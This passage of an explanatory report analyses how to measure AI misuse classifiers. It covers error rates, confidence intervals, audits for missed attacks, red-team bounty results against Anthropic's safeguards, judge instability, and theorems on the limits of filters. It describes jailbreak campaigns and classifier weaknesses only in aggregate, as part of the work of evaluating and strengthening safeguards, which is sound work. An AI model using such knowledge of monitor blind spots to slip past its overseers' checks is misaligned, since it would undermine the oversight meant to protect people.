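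Hit rates also depend on whether they are counted per attempt or per turn. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts in ExploitBench, but only after an average of 27 turns. If each attempt ended at its first flag, the hit rate was 99% per attempt and roughly 4% per turn. The per-attempt rate is more relevant to an attack that needs hundreds of turns, and the per-turn rate to one that needs a single answer.

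A percentage reduction is even less informative, because an 85% cut in fallbacks could take the rate from 2% to 0.3% or from 40% to 6%. A rate for all traffic can also be far below the rate for a particular group, as with the chemistry questions.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, they must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated moderation. The article does not define accuracy or specify which error to report. A platform could therefore publish figures like those in the first column of this section's opening table, where a classifier with a precision of 0.09% is 99% accurate.

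The duty applies to "providers of intermediary services", which include search engines, online platforms and companies that host users' content. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Article 15 doesn't mention AI models and concerns information that users provide. Answers written by a chatbot don't fit that description well, so the article probably doesn't oblige an AI developer to publish the error rates of its misuse classifiers. It clearly covers social media companies that use AI to moderate posts.

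*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common reporting templates from July 2025. The largest platforms and search engines must report every six months, and their first period under the templates ran to the end of 2025. The European Commission says the new reports make it possible, for example, to compare the *volume* of moderation decisions across platforms. Volume is a count of flags, so it has all the problems of a flag rate and also lacks a denominator.

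Davy shows in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* how little such counts reveal. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta might have caught a larger share of it or wrongly removed more harmless posts. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests at least some increase in wrongful removals. But many people never appeal, so the success rate of appeals does not measure precision.

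Davy, who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva, notes that platforms already estimate precision and hit rates for internal use. He calls the accuracy indicators published so far "essentially meaningless". Meta has argued that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. They would, but a platform could report how often its reviewers disagree alongside the estimate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic check of data quality under the common templates, and covers the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. As its title indicates, common templates have not been enough to make the reporting orderly.

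### The smallest sufficient set

A fair comparison requires running both classifiers on the same exchanges. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a documentation page for a library of AI safeguards, treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same version of the data, definition of a harmful item, metric, method of setting the threshold and test software. The library also records whether a detector was trained on the test data, and it shows missing scores as dashes so that they aren't mistaken for zeros.

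If those conditions hold, three figures are enough:

- the hit rate of each classifier at the threshold in use, for each kind of misuse, with the number of harmful exchanges tested;
- the false-alarm rate of each classifier at the same threshold, per exchange, on a sample of ordinary harmless traffic, with the number tested;
- if one classifier has the higher hit rate and the other has the lower false-alarm rate, the hit rate of one of them after moving its threshold to match the other's false-alarm rate.

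When one classifier is better on both of the first two figures, the third is unnecessary. Anyone with an estimate of the base rate can then calculate precision, F1 and the flag rate, so developers don't need to publish those separately. The counts matter because a rate from 30 exchanges is much weaker evidence than the same rate from 30,000.

Developers may worry that publishing hit rates for each kind of misuse would show attackers which kinds their classifier misses most. They could instead give those figures to an outside evaluator and publish only the result of the comparison. Publishing the false-alarm rate carries little of this risk.

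## How much evidence does it take to know an error rate?

A classifier that raises no false alarms on 30 harmless exchanges could still flag nearly one harmless exchange in ten. If its true false-alarm rate were 9%, it would flag none of the 30 about 6% of the time. The same result on 30,000 exchanges would make any rate much above 1 in 10,000 implausible. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the test result.

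### The rule of three

If the true false-alarm rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance that n harmless exchanges all pass is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a developer therefore needs about 3/0.0005, or 6,000, harmless exchanges with no false alarms. The table shows how many more exchanges are needed if false alarms occur.

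| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound | Exchanges needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 21,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 33,900 |

A classifier that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.04%, it will raise an average of 2.4 false alarms per 6,000 harmless exchanges, with only a 9% chance of raising none. The developer would need about 140,000 exchanges for a 50% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.05%. The developer should also fix the size of the test in advance, because anyone who keeps adding exchanges until the upper bound falls below the target will sometimes succeed by luck.

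The labels also have to be extremely accurate. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, 6,000 harmless exchanges produce three false alarms, so mislabelling three harmful exchanges as harmless could double the apparent rate.

The same arithmetic applies to misses. All six general models in the BELLS comparison flagged all 30 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but with so few requests, each model's miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. When a test includes errors, a two-sided interval also gives a lower limit. Fable 5's classifiers missed 3 of 410 attempts in ExploitBench, which is compatible with a miss rate between 0.15% and 2.1%. For the 0.38-point rise in refusals from Anthropic's first system, the interval is about 0.23 to 0.59 points.

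### Why misses are harder to count

Harmless exchanges are plentiful, but misses in live traffic are hidden among the exchanges the classifier let through, which normally nobody labels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the shortage of reliable labels after release as a barrier to monitoring. Such labels are often late, expensive or nonexistent.

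In the earlier service, 10 of every million exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches nine of them, so about one in a million unflagged exchanges is harmful. By the rule of three, a random audit of unflagged exchanges needs about 3 million reviews for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful exchange. At one minute each, those reviews would take 50,000 hours.

The auditor, whether a person or another AI model, also makes mistakes. An auditor with a 1% false-alarm rate would report about 30,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, along with the three or so real misses. If a second, more careful reviewer rechecked these reports and wrongly confirmed only one in 1,000 of the harmless exchanges, about 30 false reports would remain alongside the real misses. This estimate is optimistic, because the second reviewer is more likely to misjudge exchanges that the auditor misjudged than most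 others.

Even a perfect auditor who found one miss would know little about the miss rate. One miss in 3 million reviews is compatible with a rate between about 1 in 120 million exchanges and 1 in 540,000. To know the rate to within roughly 20%, the auditor would need to find about 100 misses, which would take about 100 million reviews.

### Sampling near the threshold

An audit needs fewer reviews if it samples the scores where misses are most likely. Suppose the classifier in this example has a d' of 4 and its scores follow the two-curve model. About 89% of the harmful exchanges it misses score within one standard deviation below the threshold, a band that contains 4% of all traffic. An audit of that band needs about 134,000 reviews for a 95% chance of including a miss, instead of 3 million.

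A cascade provides such a band automatically. In Anthropic's system with a probe and an external classifier, the band consists of exchanges that the probe escalated but the final score cleared. These make up a little over 5% of traffic and are an obvious place to look for misses. However, the auditor will probably make more false alarms there than elsewhere, because these exchanges look more suspicious than ordinary ones.

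The greater weakness is that this method mainly finds near misses. An attack disguised well enough to score like ordinary traffic has only about a 4% chance of falling in the band. The developer therefore also has to sample the rest of the traffic, and weight each harmful exchange found by how thinly that part was sampled. If reviewers read 1 in 10,000 of the low-scoring exchanges, each harmful one they find counts as an estimated 10,000 misses. The estimate is unbiased, but a single find can raise it from zero to 10,000.

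### Planted test cases

A developer can avoid the search by sending harmful exchanges of its own through the live system and counting how many the classifier flags. If it flags every one of 300 planted cases, the miss rate on cases of that kind is below about 1%. The developer can also use planted cases to estimate how often human reviewers miss harmful exchanges.

Planted failures test the whole system, including the connections between its parts. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a similar failure in a much less dangerous system, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automated check that decides whether a conversation has failed flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a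 set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its judgements to the final check. A few planted failures would have exposed the missing connection immediately.

With an estimate of the hit rate, the developer can also estimate the number of misses without finding any of them:

misses = confirmed hits × miss rate / hit rate

If reviewers confirm that nine of the exchanges flagged in a million are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of planted cases, it has probably missed about one harmful exchange. This estimate assumes that real harmful requests are as easy to catch as the planted ones. If real attackers disguise their requests better than the developer does, and the classifier catches only half of those requests, it has missed about nine.

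### Correcting for the auditor's errors

If the auditor's own error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the result of an audit. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the share of exchanges that the auditor reports as harmful, which consists of hits and false alarms, just as a flag rate does. Solving for the true share gives

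true share = (reported share − auditor's FA) / (auditor's H − auditor's FA)

The correction works well where harmful exchanges are common, for example among flagged exchanges. Suppose an auditor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% reviews 1,000 flags and reports 188 as harmful. The corrected precision is (0.188 − 0.01)/0.89, or 20%.

An auditor with a 1% false-alarm rate can't reliably count misses among unflagged exchanges when they are this rare. In the audit of 3 million, which contains three real misses, the auditor would report about 30,003 exchanges as harmful, compared with 30,000 if there were no misses. Chance alone makes the total vary by a few hundred. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the developer has to estimate it from a calibration set, a collection of exchanges whose true labels are known, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*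 (2025) points out. Measuring a 1% rate on 10,000 harmless exchanges leaves a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. An error of that size changes the expected number of false alarms in the audit by 3,000, a thousand times the number of real misses.

The formula can give a negative answer if the reported share is lower than the auditor's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and set any negative corrected share to zero. Its judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study could not distinguish any reported share below 3.2% from zero. Zhang and colleagues note that the correction cannot recover anything when the reported share is exactly zero, as in the food-ordering study.

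A poor auditor makes the denominator of the formula small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. Even with a reasonable auditor, the corrected result may be too uncertain to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two experimental conditions and obtained an interval from −0.146 to +0.197, so the direction of the effect remained unknown. The study also requires calibration data representative of the cases under review. An auditor calibrated on blatant misuse will have a lower hit rate on the disguised misuse that got past a classifier, so the corrected number of misses will be too low.

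### What Anthropic's red-team counts show

Red-teaming avoids searching through live traffic, because testers report the attacks that work. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the newer system, which uses a probe and an external classifier, and 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system, which uses separate request and answer classifiers. The newer system's rate is 73% lower, but it is based on a single vulnerability, which is very little evidence.

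For rare, independent events, a Poisson interval gives the range of expected counts compatible with an observed count. An observed count of 1 is compatible with an expected count from 0.025 to 5.6, and an observed count of 13 with one from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals for the true rate in the last column.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval per thousand |
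|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe plus external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, but that alone does not prove that the rates could be equal, so it is better to compare the first and last systems directly. If both had the same true rate, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have a 22% chance of being found in the newer system, which received 22% of the queries. The chance of it having at most one would be about 15%. The older system's true rate could be anything from about half the newer one's to more than 150 times as high. The newer system would have needed about 356,000 queries, 80% more than it received, with still only one vulnerability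 found, before the counts alone were enough to show that it was stronger.

These calculations overstate how much the evidence shows, because they treat every query as an independent attempt. The testers sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. A tester who finds a weakness may also turn it into several successful attacks. The study of AI reviewers handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments. The equivalent here would be to resample whole testers, but the published totals don't separate results by tester.

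The query count is also less reliable than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. This rule could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

In the campaigns for the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight target questions, gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the testers, which makes the low count for the newest system more impressive. But Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, and some of those attacks would still have counted as serious vulnerabilities.

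Other evidence favours the newer system. No tester found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail, while testers found four such attacks on the oldest system. The newer system's probe and external classifier also did well together on the 7,000 recorded exchanges, where every classifier faced the same attacks. The newer system is probably stronger than the oldest, but the red-team counts of 13 and 1 are weaker evidence of this than they appear.

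### Attacks that are not in the test

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes its 2026 work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for the larger population are wider, because the benchmark might happen to contain unusually easy or hard questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on a benchmark but not on the larger population.

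For a misuse classifier, even the wider population is too narrow, because attackers will invent requests unlike those in the test. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 5,000 harmful test requests, a miss rate of 1% with an interval from 0.7% to 1.3%. If a tenth of next month's attacks use a new disguise that succeeds half the time, the miss rate rises to 5.9%. Testing 500,000 requests of the old kind would have narrowed the interval around 1% and made the developer more confident in a rate that would not hold the next month.

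It helps to count attack techniques as well as requests. A developer could leave whole families of attack out of the training data and test whether the classifier stops each one. If the developer leaves out 10 families and the classifier stops them all, the 95% upper bound on the share of families that would defeat it is still 26%, however many requests each family contains. Even that bound assumes that future families resemble the ones the developer thought of.

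Testing of Anthropic's two-stage cascade shows how much the choice of testers matters. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find such attacks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so. More queries from the original testers might not have revealed this weakness.

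### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance addresses this larger doubt more than sampling error. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, advises developers to compare a red team's expertise, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. If the red team has less, the developer should make its task easier, for example by giving it more access or splitting up complex tasks. The red team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would and have no incentives that conflict with finding failures.

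NIST also suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they anticipate in real-world use, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. This margin allows for attackers who learn new ways around the safeguards after release. Once a model is in use, the developer should periodically test its misuse detection, including by red-teaming, and planted cases are one way to do that. The draft sets no minimum number of tests or required level of confidence.

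The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and against which attackers, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and explains why all this is sufficient. The institute wants outside organizations either to gather the evidence or to assess it. A developer that sets a maximum miss rate in the first step can calculate how large the test must be and cannot choose a more convenient target afterwards.

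*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the non-governmental research organization GovAI, is more specific about reporting. It calls for results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false-alarm rates on harmless prompts. It also calls for separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. This would make comparisons fairer, but splitting the results leaves fewer test cases in each category and makes the intervals wider.

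Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, suggest measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. In their example, a hypothetical developer estimates this effort through red-teaming, then uses the estimate in a model of how much the AI system would help attackers. Effort is easier to relate to real attackers than a failure rate per query, since few people who want to cause harm will spend hundreds of hours on a jailbreak. But small counts limit this estimate too. Finding one serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours of testing is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability. The tester who found it reported spending 30 hours.

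## Can random error be designed out?

Suppose the owner of a web server asks an AI model whether someone could break in through a known flaw in the server's software, and a misuse classifier wrongly flags the request. The cause may be random error, where the classifier's score varies a little from run to run and this time landed above the threshold. It may be systematic error, for example if the classifier scores every question about server flaws too high. Or it may be irreducible overlap, where an intruder might send exactly the same words and nothing in the classifier's input would distinguish the intruder from the owner.

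People use "noise" to mean random error, systematic error or overlap, which have different remedies. Running the classifier again helps only with random error. Better training or clearer instructions can reduce systematic error. Reducing overlap requires giving the classifier information it does not yet have.

### How often do verdicts change?

A classifier that writes out its verdict may give different verdicts on the same input. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the highest-ranked word, which removes most of this variation but not all. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the other requests a server is processing. If two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that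 only 12% to 58% of models' responses were identical across runs, even though the models always picked the highest-ranked word. The verdict on whether a response was a refusal changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied safety judges, language models that read a written policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. They ran each judge three times on identical input at a temperature of 0. They then reworded the policy, for example by restructuring sentences or moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that each new version kept the original meaning. The last column shows how many more verdicts changed after rewording than between identical runs.

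| Judge | Identical runs that disagreed | Extra changes after rewording the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash were the most consistent judges on identical input, yet rewording affected them at least as much as it affected any other judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model tested, varied a good deal from run to run, but rewording added no further variation. Consistency on identical input is therefore poor evidence that a judge applies a policy reliably. All these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary cases, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many items on which human labels differed.

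Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found a similar range, 0.13% to 9.7%, for four judges that compare the quality of answers rather than their safety. The changes were concentrated in close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on items where its verdict ever changed. The sets of top-ranked models it produced still stayed the same in all ten runs, because most of the changes cancelled out. A misuse classifier could likewise have a very stable flag rate while making almost arbitrary decisions about people near the threshold.

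*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows the same unevenness at a temperature of 1. Its two judges reversed about 14% of their verdicts on average, but many questions produced no reversals and others came close to a coin toss. The rate also depends on the material. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a Claude model that judged sets of five identical responses gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 sets written by one language model and 9 of 154 by another.

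High agreement can also mislead. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same answers in English and in five translations. On answers to advice questions, Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It gave nearly every answer the same label, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. A misuse classifier tested on ordinary traffic would also look consistent, because it would give nearly every input the same label.

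### What averaging can remove

A developer can reduce random error by running the classifier several times and averaging the scores. Let Δ be the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless exchanges. Let σ_inside be the standard deviation of one exchange's score from run to run, and σ_outside the standard deviation of the lasting differences between exchanges of the same kind. Averaging k independent runs divides the run-to-run variance by k and leaves the other variance alone:

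d' = Δ / √(σ_outside² + σ_inside²/k)

The table shows the effect when Δ is 3 and both standard deviations are 1.

| Runs averaged, k | d' | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 26% |
| 4 | 2.68 | 34% |
| 16 | 2.91 | 43% |
| No limit | 3.00 | 46% |

The first three extra runs raise d' more than all later runs combined, and d' cannot exceed 3 however many runs are added. Differences between exchanges that persist across runs, which include both systematic error and overlap, set that limit.

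Real classifiers probably gain less than this. The classifier in the table would reverse about 18% of its verdicts from one run to the next, assuming a threshold halfway between the averages and equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges. No judge in Weng and colleagues' test reversed more than 6.8%. If classifier A from the earlier comparison reversed 6.8% of its verdicts on such a test, run-to-run variation would make up about 12% of its variance under the two-curve model. Averaging over unlimited runs would then raise its d' from 2.56 to about 2.73 and lower its miss and false-alarm rates from 10% to 8.6%, so more than five in six of its errors would remain.

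Four runs also take four times as much computing time as one. A developer who can spare that much could instead add a different kind of detector, which can also cancel some of the errors that persist across runs.

If a classifier flags a particular harmful request in 90% of runs, an attacker who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Averaging the scores from several runs makes the outcome for that request more predictable, so the classifier catches it more often if its average score is above the threshold and misses it more often if the average is below.

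### A consistent classifier can be consistently wrong

Making a classifier deterministic, so that the same input always gets the same score, removes the variation between runs but none of the error. Suppose the developer of the classifier in the last table fixes its random numbers and the order of its arithmetic. Each exchange then keeps whatever score a single run happened to give it. Across many exchanges, the harmful and harmless scores overlap exactly as much as before, so d' is still 2.12 and the hit rate is still 17%.

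Engineers can reproduce and investigate a deterministic classifier's mistakes, and an attacker gains nothing by sending it the same request again. But a harmful request that passes once will pass every time, so anyone who finds one can share it.

Agreement across repeated runs is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request, yet a judge labelled its behaviour unsafe in all three identical runs. The verdict changed to safe when the researchers moved the policy's exceptions to the front, although no exception applied. Since the agent had refused, the unanimous verdict seems to have been wrong.

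The same problem affects guard models, which are language models trained to score text for safety. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, though both are harmless refusals. Across six guards, between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. The reverse happened for less than 1% of the responses it had confidently rated safe. The high figures need some caution because one flip among many paraphrases was enough to count, and a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. Several of the percentages are also round numbers (50%, 60% and 75%), which suggests that they are based on few responses.

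Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of a response a similar score. The average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate test rose slightly for five of the six guards. When they instead used the plain average of the paraphrases' scores as the common score, there were often even fewer flips, but accuracy fell. The reduction in flips came partly from pushing all scores towards "safe", since a guard that calls everything safe never changes its verdict.

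The training also did not carry over fully to new styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the share of confidently safe responses that flipped in these styles rose from 18.9% to 26.9% after training. This kind of training seems to fix mainly errors that resemble the training examples, which also limits how much a developer can expect it to help against attacks.

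Whether an error counts as random depends partly on what changes between runs. If a developer rewords the policy or the input each time and averages the results, errors caused by one particular wording start to cancel out. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives a mathematical guarantee for a similar method, which averages a detector's verdicts over many randomly altered copies of a request. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered changes to about two tokens on average, and an attacker can change far more than that.

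### Can a written policy settle the hard cases?

Dave Willner, who has worked on content moderation for nearly two decades, is optimistic about reducing systematic error. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) argues that language models can now apply a written policy with a consistency that moderation long lacked. Older classifiers learned from labelled examples, so each policy change required new labels and retraining, which often took months. A language model can take the policy itself as input, so an operator who finds a mistake can edit the text. Willner has a commercial interest in this claim because he co-founded Zentropi, which is developing such a product.

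His main example is a classifier for requests to undress real people in photographs, which he says Zentropi's system produced in about an hour. It performed well on real examples from the social network X, but he had used examples from X to build it. He had not tested it on a second collection, where he expected lower accuracy. The task also suits his argument because the requests are distinctive and, as he points out, people hardly try to disguise them.

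Weng and colleagues' results partly support Willner. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. The models had responded to what the policy required, so editing the policy had in effect moved their criterion. But moving the exceptions to the front, without changing the content, altered up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than repetition did. These were general-purpose models, while Willner's company trained its own model to follow the text of a policy over its prior habits. That training may help, but his article doesn't report a test of this kind.

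A policy can settle a case only if people agree on what the policy means. ASSEBench, one of the collections that Weng and colleagues used, gives each item a strict and a lenient human label, and the two differ on about 10% of items. A classifier that matched every strict label would still be wrong on about 10% of items by the lenient standard. More runs or a larger classifier cannot fix this, because someone first has to decide which standard is right.

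Language models differ much more when their instructions are brief. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their six judges to sort requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. For requests about matters such as financial advice and automated decisions, the share called dual-use ranged from 14% to 59% depending on the judge, and the share called safe from 13% to 81%. For requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, no judge called more than about 7% safe. A more detailed policy would probably reduce the disagreement over the first group. Willner limits his claim to categories on which people can reasonably agree, and concedes that a machine may be unable to apply a rule such as "this feels creepy".

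Anthropic says dual-use requests make cybersecurity particularly challenging for safeguards, and such requests remain difficult even when everyone agrees that defenders should get help and attackers should not. Suppose 10,000 people send the same request for a working demonstration of a known software flaw, and 9,900 of them are defenders and 100 are attackers. A classifier that reads only the request must score them all alike, so its d' within this group is 0. It must either block the 9,900 defenders or help the 100 attackers.

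### What the theorems on filtering assume

A filter may be unable to detect harm even when a request contains evidence of it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful requests from harmless ones. Every efficient filter therefore has a d' close to 0 on those requests.

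The main theorem assumes that certain problems used in cryptography take a long time to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model and no access to the model's internal workings. The researchers designed the model used in the proof, so the theorem shows that such models can exist but does not estimate how often a filter on Claude or GPT will fail. Other versions allow the filter more computing time but require a model that cooperates with the attacker. A separate theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, when judging whether an answer is harmful is itself very hard.

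Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that exploited such a flaw to steal more than $60 million. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe on their own. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also studies filters with limited computing power, and relates such limits to how developers combine trained refusals with filters on requests and answers in practice.

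Anthropic's and Google's probes read the model's internal activations, so a theorem about filters without that access does not directly apply to them, although this doesn't show that the probes succeed. The difficulty in the proof also differs from the case of the 10,000 identical requests. In the proof, the evidence of harm is in the text, and a filter with enough computing time could find it. When defenders and attackers send identical requests, the text contains no such evidence, so unlimited computing power would not help.

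### Learning more about the sender

A classifier can separate identical requests only by using information outside them. The rest of the conversation may help, for instance if it shows that the user has been repairing the same software for an hour. But extra context can also mislead a classifier. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of safeguards that read retrieved documents along with a request, distinguishes verdicts that the added text corrects from verdicts that it makes wrong.

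An account's history, which OpenAI already uses, provides more evidence, but it can also compound a systematic error. If a classifier wrongly flags a virologist's questions on Monday and those flags count as evidence on Tuesday, the virologist looks more suspicious because of the classifier's mistakes. Confirmed misuse is much better evidence than past flags.

Verified access adds evidence from outside the service. In the example of the 10,000 identical requests, suppose 60% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers have verified their identity and profession.

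| Rule | Defenders blocked | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | 9,900 | 0 |
| Block nobody | 0 | 100 |
| Block everyone without verified access | 3,960 | 5 |

Without verification, the developer would have to block 95% of people at random, including 9,405 defenders, to avoid helping more than five attackers. Verification raises d' within this group from 0 to about 1.9 without changing the classifier or the requests.

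OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes of this kind for cybersecurity. OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in early 2026 and describes it as an "identity and trust-based framework". It set out three levels of access for GPT-5.5. The default has standard safeguards, verified defenders get more precise safeguards, and a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is the most permissive but requires stronger verification and account controls. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and described a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

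Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access, for up to 75 users, adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work, so verification reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them.

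### What verification costs

The first drawback is a loss of privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also requires participants, with an exception for some organizations, to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. By default, participants must also let people review conversations that Anthropic's automated systems flag. A security team may be reluctant to accept this because its conversations may describe unrepaired weaknesses in its own systems.

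Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. A two-week wait is a minor inconvenience for a planned test but a serious one for a team responding to a break-in. OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individuals to reduce friction from safeguards. These should shorten the wait, though they can establish identity more easily than intent.

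Exclusion is harder to remedy. Anthropic's programme excludes users of its free plan, and independent researchers can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic also considers an organization's legal environment, including whether someone could compel it to share its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules may well keep out attackers, but they also exclude some defenders because of their country, their clients or the size of their firm.

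A verified-access programme may make people who stay outside it look more suspicious. In the worked example, 1 in 100 people who sent the request was an attacker. Among those without verified access, the share was 95 in 4,055, or about 1 in 43, because most defenders had left the group and most attackers remained. A developer who applied the cost rule to this group would lower its threshold, and the remaining defenders would get more false alarms even though their behaviour had not changed.

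Application reviewers can also make mistakes, either admitting an attacker or rejecting a genuine defender. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps those who can find better evidence. A defender who can't will keep facing false alarms because of one mistaken rejection.

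## How can the remaining error be budgeted?

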